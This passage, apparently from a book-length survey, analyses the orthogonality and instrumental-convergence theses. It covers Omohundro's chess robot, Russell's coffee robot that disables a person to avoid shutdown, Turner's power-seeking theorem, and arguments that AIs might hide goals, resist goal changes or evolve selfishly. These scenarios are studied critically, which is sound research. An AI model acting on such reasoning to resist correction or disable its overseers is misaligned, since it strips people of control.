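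The thesis is related to David Hume's earlier view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact without acquiring a new motive. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produced. It might be very intelligent but never form the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

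AI systems can still be predictable. If designers can build in a chosen goal, observers can expect the system to pursue it. If someone makes a digital copy of a human brain, the copy may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them. Bostrom also expects many intelligent agents to share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, because these would help with so many final goals. Language models do not fit neatly into his first two cases. Developers train them instead of writing their goals down, and the models learn from human writing without being copies of anyone's brain.

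### Swapping the goal of a planner

A chess program's goal is separate from its knowledge of the game. If a programmer changed Stockfish to play the move with the lowest score instead of the highest, it would use the same analysis to lose.

A planner that acts in the wider world could work the same way. For example, on the day before a possible storm, a program that controls a dam could use its model to predict the results of three actions.

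| Action | Electricity over the week | Chance that the town below floods |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the water back | 900 MWh | 20% |
| Release a third | 700 MWh | 5% |
| Release nearly all | 300 MWh | 1% |

The planner scores each row with a formula that expresses its goal, and takes the action with the highest score. It holds the water back if the goal is to produce as much electricity as possible, and releases nearly all of it if the goal is to make a flood as unlikely as possible. A more balanced formula might subtract 20 MWh for each percentage point of flood risk. The rows then score 500, 600 and 280, so the planner releases a third of the water. If an attacker rewrites the formula to make a flood as likely as possible, the planner holds the water back.

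The planner's predictions, including the danger to the town, are the same under all four goals, and a more accurate weather model would help with any of them. That danger affects the planner's choice only if the formula includes it. The programs with the electricity and flood goals take the same action here, so an observer could not tell indifference from malice, and the town faces a 20% risk either way.

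The example assumes that one part of a system makes predictions and another part scores them. Brains and neural networks are not obviously divided this way, and some of the more serious objections to the thesis start from this point.

### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He considers the original false if taken literally, because of goals like wanting to be much less efficient, or goals so complex that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. He excludes such cases and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He informally defines an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions.

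He begins with agents that have no practical limits. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can turn that measurement into a reward signal, and AIXI maximizes any reward signal it receives. So for every measurable goal there is, in theory, an agent that pursues it about as well as any agent could. This argument is convincing but doesn't establish much, since AIXI cannot exist.

Armstrong extends the argument to agents that could physically exist by imagining an AIXI-like designer with unlimited resources that has to build the most effective physical agent for some goal G. Anyone who thinks no efficient agent could have goal G must believe that this designer would fail, that a human society would fail even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong adds that a society can itself act like an agent, and a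 rich one that badly wanted paperclips would surely become very good at making them. The argument is not quite a proof, because the best physical agent for some goals might still not be very intelligent. But critics still have the hard job of explaining why planning should work for some goals and fail for others.

Armstrong then asks which goals people could give to an AI, assuming that they can build one at the human level. If the design contains an explicit scoring formula, as in the dam example, a programmer can replace it. For other designs, he points to the variety of people, who include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. A digital copy of a brain could have any goal that some person has had. People will do an even wider range of things with a gun to their head, such as fill in forms or walk dogs with great care. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the hostage into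 one system, in which a simple subroutine measures progress towards G and punishes a more intelligent subroutine whose overriding goal is to survive. This would greatly extend the range of goals, but if the hostage learned to fool the gunman, it would stop working towards G.

AI far beyond the human level is the hardest case, because the process that creates it might be able to reach only certain goals. Armstrong distinguishes incompleteness, where large categories of goals are out of reach, from convergence, where all superintelligences that people design end up with one of a few goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely. Designers have a strong reason to build a superintelligence that shares their goal, so convergence would mean that they fail for almost every goal, even when they foresee the problem and try to prevent it.

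He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the action that best achieves G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So if superintelligence is possible only with certain goals, nobody can build an oracle. A critic who doubts that an oracle would answer honestly whatever the purpose of the question has to explain why a machine could be excellent at prediction only if it also cared how people used its predictions.

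Armstrong admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker, and that he has not "proved" the thesis for agents people could build. He concludes that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on those agents' final goals. He expects the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals, so for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not make those goals good.

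### Would a superintelligence obey moral truth?

Many people doubt that a mind could understand everything except that it should not turn people into paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) points out that this objection needs three assumptions: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but concedes that if they do, most of his own reasoning fails.

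If it does not hold, he sees a simple reason for an agent to keep its goal. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has to judge "better" by its present standard, the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. Yudkowsky's insect likewise could change its tastes but has no reason to.

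In exceptional cases, the maximizer would agree to change its goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then agree because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström also admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. Someone who believes that moral truth motivates every intelligent mind will reject that assumption.

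The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, takes the objection seriously because its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. But Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement.

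A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice but feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor is not making sincere moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting".

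A critic could still make the bolder claim that understanding morality causes any mind to behave morally, but that is an empirical claim, and psychopaths may be counterexamples. Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not spare humanity. Häggström describes a scenario from Bostrom in which the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that obeyed it might rearrange all matter, including human brains, into whatever structure produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

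### Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis under Bostrom's definition of intelligence. They object to its use in a common argument about risk, which adds the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and concludes that such AI could destroy humanity.

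They think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning human abilities in virtually all domains, only greater. The thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine that exceeded humans in everything should be able to do so too. If the thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the two premises do not combine into a valid argument.

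Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order. The general has to work out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program with only the soldier's kind of intelligence never considers anything outside the board, so it threatens nobody. It becomes dangerous once it can realize that it will not win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go, and say that drawing the line there "seems to be arbitrary".

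Häggström replies that a system can consider a thought without accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject the idea because it is intelligent. For a program whose only goal is to win at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" is false if killing them does not make it lose any games. If the sentence instead means that killing humans would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the program can accept it as true and still have no reason to act on it.

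This reply seems right about an agent that has one fixed goal. Müller and Cannon's general is not a counterexample, because she gives up a battle to win the war, which was already her goal. But their objection gives some reason to doubt that every broadly capable system would have one fixed goal. Bostrom himself mentions people who decide to have a child they do not yet care much about, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. Dung suggests that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to eat, which people do not revise, or that humans may differ from AI systems. Neither suggestion rules out an AI whose goals are as loosely organized as a person's and change over time.

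Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of picturing an agent's goal as tracing a path as the agent reflects and changes. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could settle almost anywhere. If every intelligent mind is bound to follow moral truth, all paths end at the same point. There might also be a limited number of stable end points, and designers would then have to make sure a system started near a good one.

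### Do values and intelligence develop together?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the separation between knowledge and goals that the dam example relies on, arguing that the two evolved together in living things. An animal that spits out a bitter berry both predicts that the berry is poisonous and judges it bad. Animals' needs direct what they notice, so they do not first build a neutral picture of the world and then decide what matters in it.

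Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to determine what is relevant. Otherwise it runs into the frame problem, the impossibility of checking every consequence that might matter. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to examine some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Language models avoid the problem by generating plausible continuations directly, and what is plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote the training text. If a user asks for the most efficient paperclip factory, the model will not suggest human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

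The calculation shows that no agent can examine everything, whether its goals are good or bad. Stockfish has a single fixed goal, and it avoids examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because its evaluator guides the search. Heylighen grants that such shortcuts exist but says they are specific to one kind of problem, so a system devoted to one goal would be stuck in a small niche. This describes Stockfish reasonably well, but it doesn't follow that a broad system must have human values, because relevance depends on the goal. The dam planner has to track the same rainfall and gates whether it aims to flood the town or protect it.

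Human writing is also full of liars and murderers, so a model trained on it learns something about how they plan. Heylighen discusses "jail-breaking", in which users get around a model's safeguards to get help with harmful requests. This would be impossible if the model could use its knowledge only to serve good values. His argument is much more convincing as an account of what training on human text tends to produce than as a claim about what is impossible.

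*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a related distinction between an agent's final goal and the way the agent pursues it. Hume's gap between facts and values may protect the goal, but it is less clear that it protects the means. A trained system could have an odd goal and still have learned decent habits in choosing means, whereas the dam planner has no place for such habits.

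A 2026 post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality, but argues that so simple a goal would be unlikely to survive in systems that reflect on themselves, improve themselves and compete. The maximizer would have to keep redefining "paperclip" as its physics advanced and resist useful changes to its own motivation, all while competing with rivals that pursued power and intelligence directly. Following the philosopher Nick Land, the post expects the winners to be agents that value intelligence for its own sake. As weak evidence, it cites human history, in which an evolved urge to explore the next valley has grown into mapping the cosmic microwave background.

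The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximizer can study physics and improve itself as a means to making paperclips. The post accepts this but argues that such an agent would still lose in the long run. It doesn't estimate how much a simple goal would handicap an agent, and the handicap might be trivial for a superintelligence. One reader pointed out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat a few clever ones. A paperclip maximizer might also win early and shut down the competition, a possibility the post calls "the real crux". The human evidence is ambiguous too, since people's goals have changed as their knowledge grew but have not converged on the pursuit of intelligence.

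Heylighen and the 2026 post both argue that goals and intelligence are not independent, but they predict opposite results. Heylighen expects AI to absorb human values and try to please its users, because people select AI systems for being useful. In the post's scenario, competition among self-improving agents would produce a drive for more intelligence, with no particular concern for humans. Heylighen's account is closer to the present, when companies decide which models to train and sell, but that could change if AI systems began designing and deploying their successors without much human control.

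### Possible, easy to build, likely

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that any combination of intelligence and goal is possible, that all combinations are equally easy to build, and that all are equally likely to come out of a given training method. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (Cooper, 2022) argues that writers on AI risk defend the first claim but then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated. The classic argument supports only the first claim. Bostrom states in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build one.

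Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, includes a strong form of the thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. If an alien offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble thinking about how to make paperclips. This is a good argument that intelligence can serve a strange goal, but it doesn't show how to give a machine that goal. In the dam program, changing the goal means rewriting a formula. A neural network may contain no such formula, so its developers have to change its behaviour through training and then find out what they have produced.

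Bostrom also makes a stronger claim than that such systems are possible. He writes that a machine that only wants to calculate pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. This was a natural assumption when people expected programmers to write goals by hand, since "calculate pi" is much shorter to write down than human values. It looks more doubtful now, because developers of language models get much of human morality into their systems, at least as knowledge and as a way of talking, just by training on human text, while nobody has built a broadly capable system that cares only about pi.

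How likely a system is to end up with a given goal depends on how it is trained. Dung observes that developers can train a reinforcement-learning system to excel at maximizing more or less any reward function, as long as the rewards are not too rare. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever because that collected points. So specialized skill is compatible with many different rewards, including pointless ones. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some kinds of training produce broad ability, they will also affect which goals the system has.

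How much anyone should worry depends on how likely a catastrophe is, as well as whether it is possible. Häggström defends the risk argument partly on the grounds that a "risk" requires only a probability above zero, but he stresses that he does not mean a tiny probability. He puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly 10%, for reasons he gives in a separate book. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for confidence, the hope that intelligence brings good goals with it, but the thesis alone is not enough to derive a figure like 10%.

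*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists observations that would count against its view. One would be increasingly capable models that kept exactly the goals they were trained on while their understanding of the world changed greatly. Another would be self-modifying systems that used this ability to protect arbitrary goals they had inherited. A third would be agents with narrow, rigid goals regularly beating intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

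## Whether capable systems acquire survival drives: the dispute from 2008 on

According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence does not determine its final goal. Several theorists have argued that even a system with an unknown goal will probably have a reason to stay in operation, because it can't achieve much when it is off. Critics reply that this argument projects an animal instinct onto machines.

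### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a talk on "basic AI drives" at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he uses a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

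Omohundro counts any system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is a neural network or a theorem prover. A powerful enough system could change its own software, and he expects it to use this ability to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without improving its situation. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can avoid all such waste only by acting as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a score.

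Omohundro then derives the drives. The system will protect its utility function, because a future version with a different one would work towards something else. It will protect itself, because the robot can't play chess while it is switched off. It will also acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care who gets hurt in the process. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that if the robot expects its operator to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the operator, because a utility function that counts only chess games does not penalize murder.

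Omohundro wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, while people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

Stockfish plays chess extremely well but does none of these things. It takes no account of how many games it will play in future, and it has no representation of the computer it runs on or the person at the keyboard. Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to a system that has a goal extending into the future and can work out that someone could switch it off. A narrow program can excel without such knowledge, but a system that can do most human jobs would probably have it.

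### Survival as a means and survival as an instinct

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Survival is one example, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then. People often value survival for its own sake, but an artificial agent could protect itself without valuing survival in that way.

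Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". Omohundro used it for any tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, but the word suggests an urge that the agent feels and can sometimes resist through willpower. Bostrom points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill out a tax return, yet nobody would say humans have a drive to do so.

Animals, by contrast, get their drive for self-preservation from natural selection. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this instinct increases the number of offspring in nearly all circumstances. The exceptions include insects that die defending their hive and parents that risk their lives for their young. An animal inherits its fear from ancestors that avoided danger, so it does not have to work out that death would stop it from breeding.

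These two causes would lead to different behaviour in some situations.

| Situation | Agent with a survival instinct | Agent that values survival only as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Its task is finished | Still avoids shutdown | Has no reason to avoid shutdown |
| An identical copy will continue the task | Still protects itself | Has little reason to protect itself |
| Shutdown would help the task | Is reluctant | Accepts |
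| Operators will keep it running but change its final goal | Has little reason to object | Has a strong reason to object |

Bostrom considers keeping the same final goal even more fundamental than survival for such agents, because software can copy itself or move to another machine. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it.

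The first row of the table is also less reassuring than it seems, because some tasks never end. A machine whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible always has more to make, so its operators could find it as hard to switch off as a machine that feared being shut down.

### The 2019 exchange between LeCun, Zador and Russell

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued against such fears in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American. They think people associate intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in primate history, where intelligence helped individuals gain status and have more offspring. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, and does not itself create a wish to dominate. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival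 instinct.

Zador and LeCun also argue from other intelligent animals that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract in Popular Science from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He calls climate change and nuclear war serious challenges and an AI takeover much more dubious. He argues that being smart is different from wanting something, and that humans do both because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. He also finds it implausible that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the world without testing it.

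These are good arguments against the idea that a clever machine must become ambitious, but they don't answer Omohundro, who never assumed a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in an online debate about the Scientific American article. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said the robot's best plan is to press the button, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

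Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1, nothing else counts, and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. The expected value is 0.99 if the robot leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the formula offsets it.

LeCun and Zador thought the set-up was unrealistic. Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a 2% risk of failure, it is worth only 0.98, and the robot should leave the person alone. LeCun objected that any sensible designer would add a safeguard to the objective. If the objective subtracts 0.5 for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 0.5. He compared leaving out such terms to building cars without brakes. He also noted that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

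All three calculations are correct on their own assumptions. Zador's depends on people still being able to retaliate effectively, so it is less reassuring about a system much more powerful than they are. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without harming anyone, for example by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

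LeCun's safeguard works if designers know what to penalize or can correct their mistakes later. He said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, when the side effects became clear. Russell took this as evidence for his own view, since the company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Facebook's software could not stop engineers from changing its objective, but according to Omohundro and Bostrom, a more capable system acting on a fixed goal would have a reason to prevent such changes. LeCun's method of correction might therefore fail for the systems that most need it.

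The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also took part, thought the main disagreement was over whether people can give machines the right objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to humanity's existence.

### Turner's theorem through a toy case

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked whether the worry about power-seeking has a mathematical basis or is only anthropomorphism. They studied Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one.

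In a simple case, an agent has to choose between shutting down and staying on. Shutdown leads to a single end state, Off, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others, A, B and C. The agent remains in whichever state it reaches, and only the reward there matters. If the four rewards are drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, with no ties, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best plan avoids shutdown three times in four. If staying on led to 99 end states, the best plan would avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

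The same result holds for a fixed set of rewards. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the four end states. Off is the better choice in the six where it gets the 10, and staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the end states reachable by one choice contain a copy of those reachable by another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

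"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the agent gets an average of 1/2 from Off and 3/4 from choosing the best of A, B and C.

The best plan in the toy case also ends in A only one time in four, so the agent avoids A just as often as it avoids Off. Turner and colleagues similarly point out that a robot in a room will tend not to stay forever in any one spot. It may still pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, but it cannot come back from being shut down.

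Pac-Man is a larger example. When a ghost kills the player, the game freezes in one final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding ghosts is therefore best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. The same tendency can be benign. A robot moving through a room will usually avoid breaking a vase right away, because that would reduce its options.

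More power does not always make a plan better. Suppose one path leads to three end states, and a second path reaches only two of them, but sooner. The first path gives the agent more power, but if rewards are assigned at random, it is best only when the third state has the highest reward, which happens one time in three.

The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal plan in a finite environment it can fully observe. The broadest result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time, or discounts the future very little. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards, so some reward functions are much more likely than others. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would hoard resources at the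 expense of others.

Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it learns one of the goals compatible with its training. But Turner has warned that trained systems do not necessarily try to maximize the reward used in their training. If he is right, a theorem about optimal plans is a poor guide to what training will produce.

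### Objections from Thorstad and Gallow

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting shutdown as a single state. He imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the toy case had ten dream states in place of Off, there would be 13 end states, and the best plan would lead to Dreamland about 77% of the time.

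Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If real agents would behave in this way, engineers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that ten ways of counting sheep are much the same, the number of end states is a poor guide to what it will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer, which does seem more plausible. The Legg–Hutter measure has a similar weakness, since its rankings depend on how someone chooses to describe the environments. But the objection to counting end states does not affect Omohundro's argument, which relies on what a switched-off machine cannot do.

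The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also studied the question formally. Thorstad reports that Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower humans. Removing people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also favour keeping options open without trying to make them as secure as possible. In the toy case, it may choose the branch with three end states without using any resources to ensure that it never loses one of them.

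Gallow also argues that agents with different goals may naturally pursue different intermediate strategies, a point that *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) discusses. A machine that calculates pi could use nearly unlimited computing power, while one that counts the sand on Boracay needs access to the beach and needs the sand to stay in place. Both have a reason to keep running, but that reason may explain only a small part of what they do.

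Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent may not pursue power by every available means, even if power is useful to it. He could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The convergence thesis would support a prediction of catastrophe only if it established that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the argument from convergence needs substantial extra assumptions. Heylighen adds that the agents in these scenarios usually have one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents, including humans, do not.

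Omohundro expects self-improving systems to lose this untidiness and end up with a single consistent utility function. But one function can include many concerns. A system that valued its task, honesty and human safety could have perfectly consistent preferences, so pressure towards consistency does not favour the chess-obsessed sociopath.

Designers would still have to give the system the right concerns. Russell has imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that a language model can recognize what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of how a model would act if it could carry the plan out.

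### Natural selection among AI systems

Zador and LeCun's argument assumes that AI has not gone through natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI will undergo it. He says natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that species that are selfish towards others usually have an advantage over altruistic ones.

Boudry and Friederich set out the three conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks adopts from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems can meet all three, since companies release different models, drop the less successful ones and reuse features of the others. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies and governments give their most effective agents more and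 more autonomy. He predicts that these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Suppose an AI helps people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. This counts as selfish because it reduces human control, even if the AI did exactly what its users asked. Humans could lose control through many such steps without any machine having something like a human desire for power.

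Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many obedient dogs with low aggression, partly by killing or refusing to breed dogs that threatened people. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not compete in the wild and produce its own successor.

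A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selfishness and a desire for dominance will not appear by default when the people selecting the systems want something else.

Competition might make those people careless, but Boudry and Friederich observe that aviation and nuclear power became much safer in competitive markets. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because a system with general abilities, unlike a reactor, could cause harm in too many ways for safety engineers to list.

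Engineers also understand deep learning systems much less well than they understand reactors. Boudry and Friederich reply that crop breeders made progress for a long time without knowing about DNA. But some potato varieties turned poisonous along the way. So breeders can avoid making a plant selfish without understanding its genes, but they may select for something harmful without noticing.

Another objection is that an AI might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection cannot explain how it became selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but deception does not require selfishness. A system with any goal that its developers would want to remove could have an instrumental reason to hide that goal. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope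 of their paper.

Like Hendrycks, they expect that AI systems would develop animal-like agency and aggressively resist shutdown if the systems went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money over many generations. But they doubt that superintelligent systems would submit to this process, because such systems could plan their own development instead.

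### Drexler on what training selects

Eric Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (2026) compares what developers select with what evolution selects. Evolution acts on whole organisms, and an organism that dies before breeding passes nothing on. Every cognitive ability in animals therefore exists because it served survival and reproduction. In machine learning, developers keep the parameters, designs and training procedures that perform well on a set of tasks, and they do not select for the system's own persistence.

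AI can therefore do without much that animals need. An animal has to keep itself alive and act without prompting, while an AI system can start when someone needs it, do one job and stop. Drexler gives the example of a fleet in which every machine benefits from what the others learn, so the knowledge can persist without any individual machine surviving. He also writes that a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play often, or at all. The goal of Omohundro's robot is to play as much good chess as it can over its whole existence, whereas a real program's goal may be only to win the current game.

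Drexler accepts instrumental convergence for systems that act on final goals, but complains that many people drop this condition and apply the thesis to anything intelligent. He also allows that language models can learn survival-oriented behaviour from human writing, and that some kinds of reinforcement learning could produce it. But he thinks developers could change such learned patterns more easily than a drive that a whole organism is built around. He worries more about systems that become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media algorithms did when companies optimized them for engagement.

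Drexler also argues that people who expect dangerous AI agents must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes one, while he only has to show that some capable systems can remain under control. He proposes dividing large projects among AI systems that draft plans, people who choose between the plans, and other AI systems that carry out limited tasks and monitor the results. This is a good answer to the claim that capable AI must be an independent agent. But a person who fears a catastrophe doesn't need to claim that every system would be dangerous, since one powerful system might be enough. Companies also might not use a safer design if another is cheaper or faster.

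### The remaining factual disagreements

Pinker, LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence alone does not create a fear of death or a wish to rule, and Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell do not claim that it does. Russell's coffee robot shows that a system can have a reason to resist shutdown without either. Turner's theorem formalizes this for optimal agents, but it does not establish how often training will produce such agents or how far they would go to avoid shutdown.

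The most important factual question is whether developers are building systems that pursue outcomes beyond the task in front of them. Drexler thinks training mostly produces systems that respond to requests. A general agent that works for weeks towards a result comes closer to meeting Omohundro's conditions, because it has to plan ahead and an interruption could ruin the plan. Even then, it might prioritize obeying its operators over finishing.

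Hendrycks and his critics disagree mainly about who will do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich assume that people will continue to decide which systems to copy and will notice dangerous traits in time. Drexler notes that AI systems already help to design, train and evaluate other AI systems. As people hand over more of this work, the comparison with dog breeding becomes weaker. But the AI systems could select for qualities that people want, so selection need not be blind.

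Experiments can help separate the possible causes of resistance to shutdown. If a system resists only while its task is unfinished, and stops resisting when a copy can take over, it is probably treating survival as a means of finishing the task. If it still resists when the task is done or a copy can take over, it may have learned to imitate human fear, or it may have another goal unknown to the experimenters.

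## How one system came to do many tasks, 2017–2022

Omohundro, Bostrom and Turner started with an agent that has a goal and asked what it would do if it were very capable. The developers who made AI broader were mostly trying to get good performance on many tasks without building a new system for each. Between 2017 and 2022 they went from a learning method that could master several board games to single networks that could attempt almost any task a person could describe in writing.

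### AlphaZero's three separate players

In 2016 the chess program Stockfish still scored positions using features that people had designed by hand, such as king safety and pawn structure. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of a game and learned the rest by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

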